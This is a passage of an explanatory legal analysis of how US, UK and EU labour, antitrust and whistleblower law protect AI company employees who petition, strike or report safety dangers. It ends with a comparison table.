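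A letter warning that a company's model is unsafe resembles the handbill, and may not be protected even if it is connected to a labour dispute. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minneapolis who wanted paid sick leave put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick staff. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the franchise could fire them for disloyalty. Companies that have themselves warned the public about AI would find it harder to call such a letter disloyal, but a judge might still distinguish general warnings about AI from telling customers that the company's latest model is dangerous.

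Section 7 also offers little protection for leaking. Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* describes an NLRB advice memo of March 2026 about an employee who posted a password-protected link to an internal meeting where people discussed sensitive business information. The memo concluded that the company could fire the employee for breaking its confidentiality policy.

### Replacement, partial strikes and boycotts

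A company can't fire staff for a lawful strike over pay or working conditions, but it can hire permanent replacements. The strikers stay on a recall list and may wait a long time for a vacancy. This is less of a threat to a researcher whom nobody can replace. Staff who strike against an illegal act by the company, such as firing an organiser, can get their jobs back even if the company has to dismiss their replacements.

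*Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, explains that courts have excluded certain "partial" and "intermittent" stoppages from the right to strike. Employees who keep coming to work and drawing their pay but decline some of their duties are usually in a partial strike. Researchers in California who held a research strike, doing only safety work and refusing to improve the product, would probably have less legal protection than if they had all stayed at home, even though their protest would do users less harm.

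Strikers can also lose protection if they stop work without taking reasonable precautions against imminent danger to the employer's property. They therefore have a legal as well as a moral reason to hand over a running model safely. They should try to agree on any emergency cover with managers beforehand, so that the company can't later call it a partial strike.

In *Eastex*, the Supreme Court listed earlier decisions that protected people who honoured another employer's picket line, though it didn't endorse how each had balanced the interests involved. But unions may not strike to force one company to stop doing business with another. If staff at a cloud provider stopped work to make their employer stop serving an AI laboratory whose employees were on strike, they would probably be taking part in an illegal secondary boycott. According to the general counsel's guidance, employees who join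 an unlawful strike can lose their jobs without a right to reinstatement.

The ban on secondary boycotts applies even when the motive is political. In 1980 the American dockworkers' union refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that this was an illegal secondary boycott, even though the union sought nothing for its members. A union strike to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract might be challenged on the same grounds, although the union's lawyers could argue that the dispute is with Google's own conduct. The ban applies to labour organisations and their agents, not to individuals acting without one, but a staff committee that deals with management over grievances can count as a labour organisation.

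### Agreements between rival companies' staff

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. Employees compete for jobs, so without an exemption, courts could treat a union as a cartel. Congress therefore declared in the Clayton Act of 1914 that human labour is not a commodity, and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 stopped federal courts from issuing injunctions in most labour disputes. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court read these laws together and held that a union is exempt as long as it acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with non-labour groups.

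Suppose researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic agree to refuse work on a design that hides a model's reasoning. They don't lose the exemption just because they work for rivals, since unions have long organised whole industries and the 1932 law covers disputes among people in the same industry. The aim of the refusal is a bigger difficulty. The researchers are bargaining about their own duties if they want a contract term that lets them decline such work, but a court may doubt that this is a labour dispute if they want to keep the design off the market because it endangers the public.

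The researchers would be at greater legal risk if their executives were involved. In 1945 the Supreme Court held that a New York electricians' union had lost its antitrust exemption by joining manufacturers and contractors in a scheme to keep outside firms' equipment out of the city. A chief executive who privately encouraged the researchers' refusal could turn it into a similar scheme. Private parties who win an antitrust case can claim three times their losses, so Astral Codex Ten is too optimistic in expecting any sanctions to be weak.

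Losing the exemption wouldn't automatically make the agreement illegal. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that strikers who had occupied a stocking factory and stopped its shipments hadn't broken antitrust law, because they weren't trying to control the market for stockings. Researchers who only want to avoid working on a dangerous design themselves could make a similar argument, but it would be harder to make if their stated goal were to stop every company from selling the design. Anyone asked to join such an agreement should first get advice from a lawyer who doesn't work for her employer.

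### Strikes in the United Kingdom

In Britain a strike normally breaches the strikers' contracts, and an employer could sue a union for organising one. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 protects the union if it is acting over a *trade dispute*, meaning a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates wholly or mainly to subjects listed in the Act. The list includes pay, physical conditions, dismissals, the allocation of work and the duties of employment, but not military customers.

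A union might bring ethical objections within the legal protection for trade disputes by asking for a change to its members' duties. In 1977, BBC technicians planned to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this wasn't a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. Lord Cross later warned in the House of Lords that a union couldn't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute simply by demanding a new term. Google DeepMind's organisers want an individual right to refuse projects. This would be a real change to people's duties, so it has a better chance of qualifying than a demand that Google cancel its contracts, though a judge would still ask what the strike was mainly about.

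The union must also win a secret ballot and give the employer notice, which the Employment Rights Act 2025 cut from fourteen days to ten. The Act also provides for abolishing the rule that at least half the eligible members must vote, but ministers set the date, so organisers need to check which rule applies on the day they open a ballot. If the action is lawful and official, dismissing someone for taking part is automatically unfair, whether or not they belong to the union. People who join an unofficial strike, which union members begin without their union's authority, generally can't claim unfair dismissal.

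British law protects a research strike more than American law does, because a union can ballot for "action short of a strike" as well as a full strike. An employer may still withhold pay from staff who do only part of their jobs. Secondary action is not protected, so a union couldn't lawfully call out DeepMind's staff in support of strikers at Anthropic's London office, and a pause across several companies would need a separate dispute and ballot at each.

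Britain has no close equivalent of section 7 for employees who sign a petition without a union. Someone dismissed for signing would mostly depend on ordinary unfair dismissal law, which usually requires two years' service, falling to six months in January 2027.

### Disclosure in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against *covered employees* who report certain dangers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes these employees as staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and calls the term's scope ambiguous. Early drafts covered far more people, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch argue that the state could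 make up for some of the law's weaknesses through its interpretation.

Of the three employees at the company that releases a model it can't control, the safety researcher who tested the model is covered. The pretraining researcher may not be, although her work contributed most to the danger, and the office engineer almost certainly isn't. Those two could still rely on an older provision, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, but only to report something they reasonably believe is illegal.

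The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the state's AI safety law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it is little help to an employee worried about a Pentagon contract.

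The statute protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, according to its text on FindLaw. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators. If the company retaliates, the employee must show that her report contributed to its decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons.

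Someone who backs a colleague's report has the same rights if she meets these conditions herself, because SB 53 doesn't reserve protection for the first person to disclose. In a 2023 case about a bartender who had complained to her boss about unpaid wages, the California Supreme Court ruled that telling people what they already know can still be a disclosure under section 1102.5. SB 53 also uses the verb "disclose", so a court would probably read it the same way. But the first person's protection doesn't extend to the second, so if a safety tester reports a danger and a recruiter confirms it, only the tester is clearly protected.

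These rules are largely untested. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

### Federal law and the proposed Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of publicly traded companies if they report suspected fraud on shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a superior. On 27 November a federal judge in California let WhatsApp's former cybersecurity chief proceed with a retaliation claim over his reports that Meta had misled investors about privacy (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*). An Anthropic employee who believes that the company has misled investors about its safety tests could make a similar report now that its shares are publicly traded. She couldn't rely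 on the Act if she went to a newspaper. Two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a Seattle reporter lost their case on this point in 2011.

A broader federal law has been proposed but not passed, so nobody can rely on it yet. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to committee on 15 May 2025 and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. It would protect people who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers about security holes and other dangers, and would entitle those who suffered retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay. It would cover later disclosers as well as the first, and also people who assist an investigation, as second disclosers often do.

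### Disclosure in Europe

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects current and former workers, whatever their job, who have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The directive covers more employees than California's law and lets them report to a wider range of recipients, but the report has to concern a breach of the law. An employee has a weaker claim if she thinks that a model is dangerous but that her company has followed every rule. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

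The directive treats a second report the same as the first, and it also protects colleagues who help a whistleblower. Its preamble excludes people who report information that is already fully public. Someone who confirms that a disputed leak is genuine can argue that her confirmation is new information, but repeating an admitted fact wouldn't qualify for protection.

British law is clearer that bringing known information to someone's attention counts as a disclosure. It also covers dangers to health and safety even if nobody has broken the law. An engineer in a London office might therefore have protection that one in San Francisco lacks.

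Legal protection is harder to get for going to the press in both the EU and Britain. One way to qualify is to have first reported the matter through an official channel without getting a proper response. The person speaking to the press must have made that report herself. A colleague's failed complaint doesn't count, though it may give her a good moral reason to skip the step. She can also qualify in other ways. For instance, the EU rules can protect her if the danger is imminent, and the British rules can protect her if she reasonably expects her employer to punish her for reporting internally.

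Strike law differs from one EU country to another, so the table gives a single European answer only for disclosures.

| Act | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition about working conditions | Protected, except for supervisors and other excluded staff | Mainly if it is union activity | National law |
| Public letter about a product or customer | Usually unprotected | Ordinary dismissal law | National law |
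| Full strike over working conditions | No dismissal, but permanent replacement is possible | Protected after a valid union ballot | National law |
| Strike over a product or customer | Usually unprotected, and a union may break the boycott ban | Probably not a trade dispute | National law |
| Research strike | Usually unprotected | Protected if balloted and part of a trade dispute | National law |
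| Strike to support another company's staff | Sometimes protected, but not as a secondary boycott | Unprotected | National law |
| Report of a danger to an authority | In California, covered employees; other staff only for illegal acts | Protected, if the authority is a suitable one | Protected for breaches of the AI Act |
| Backing a colleague's report to an authority | As for the first report, if she qualifies herself | As for the first report | As for the first report, unless the facts are fully public |
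| Confirming a leak to a reporter | Rarely protected | Only if she meets strict conditions herself | Only if she meets strict conditions herself |
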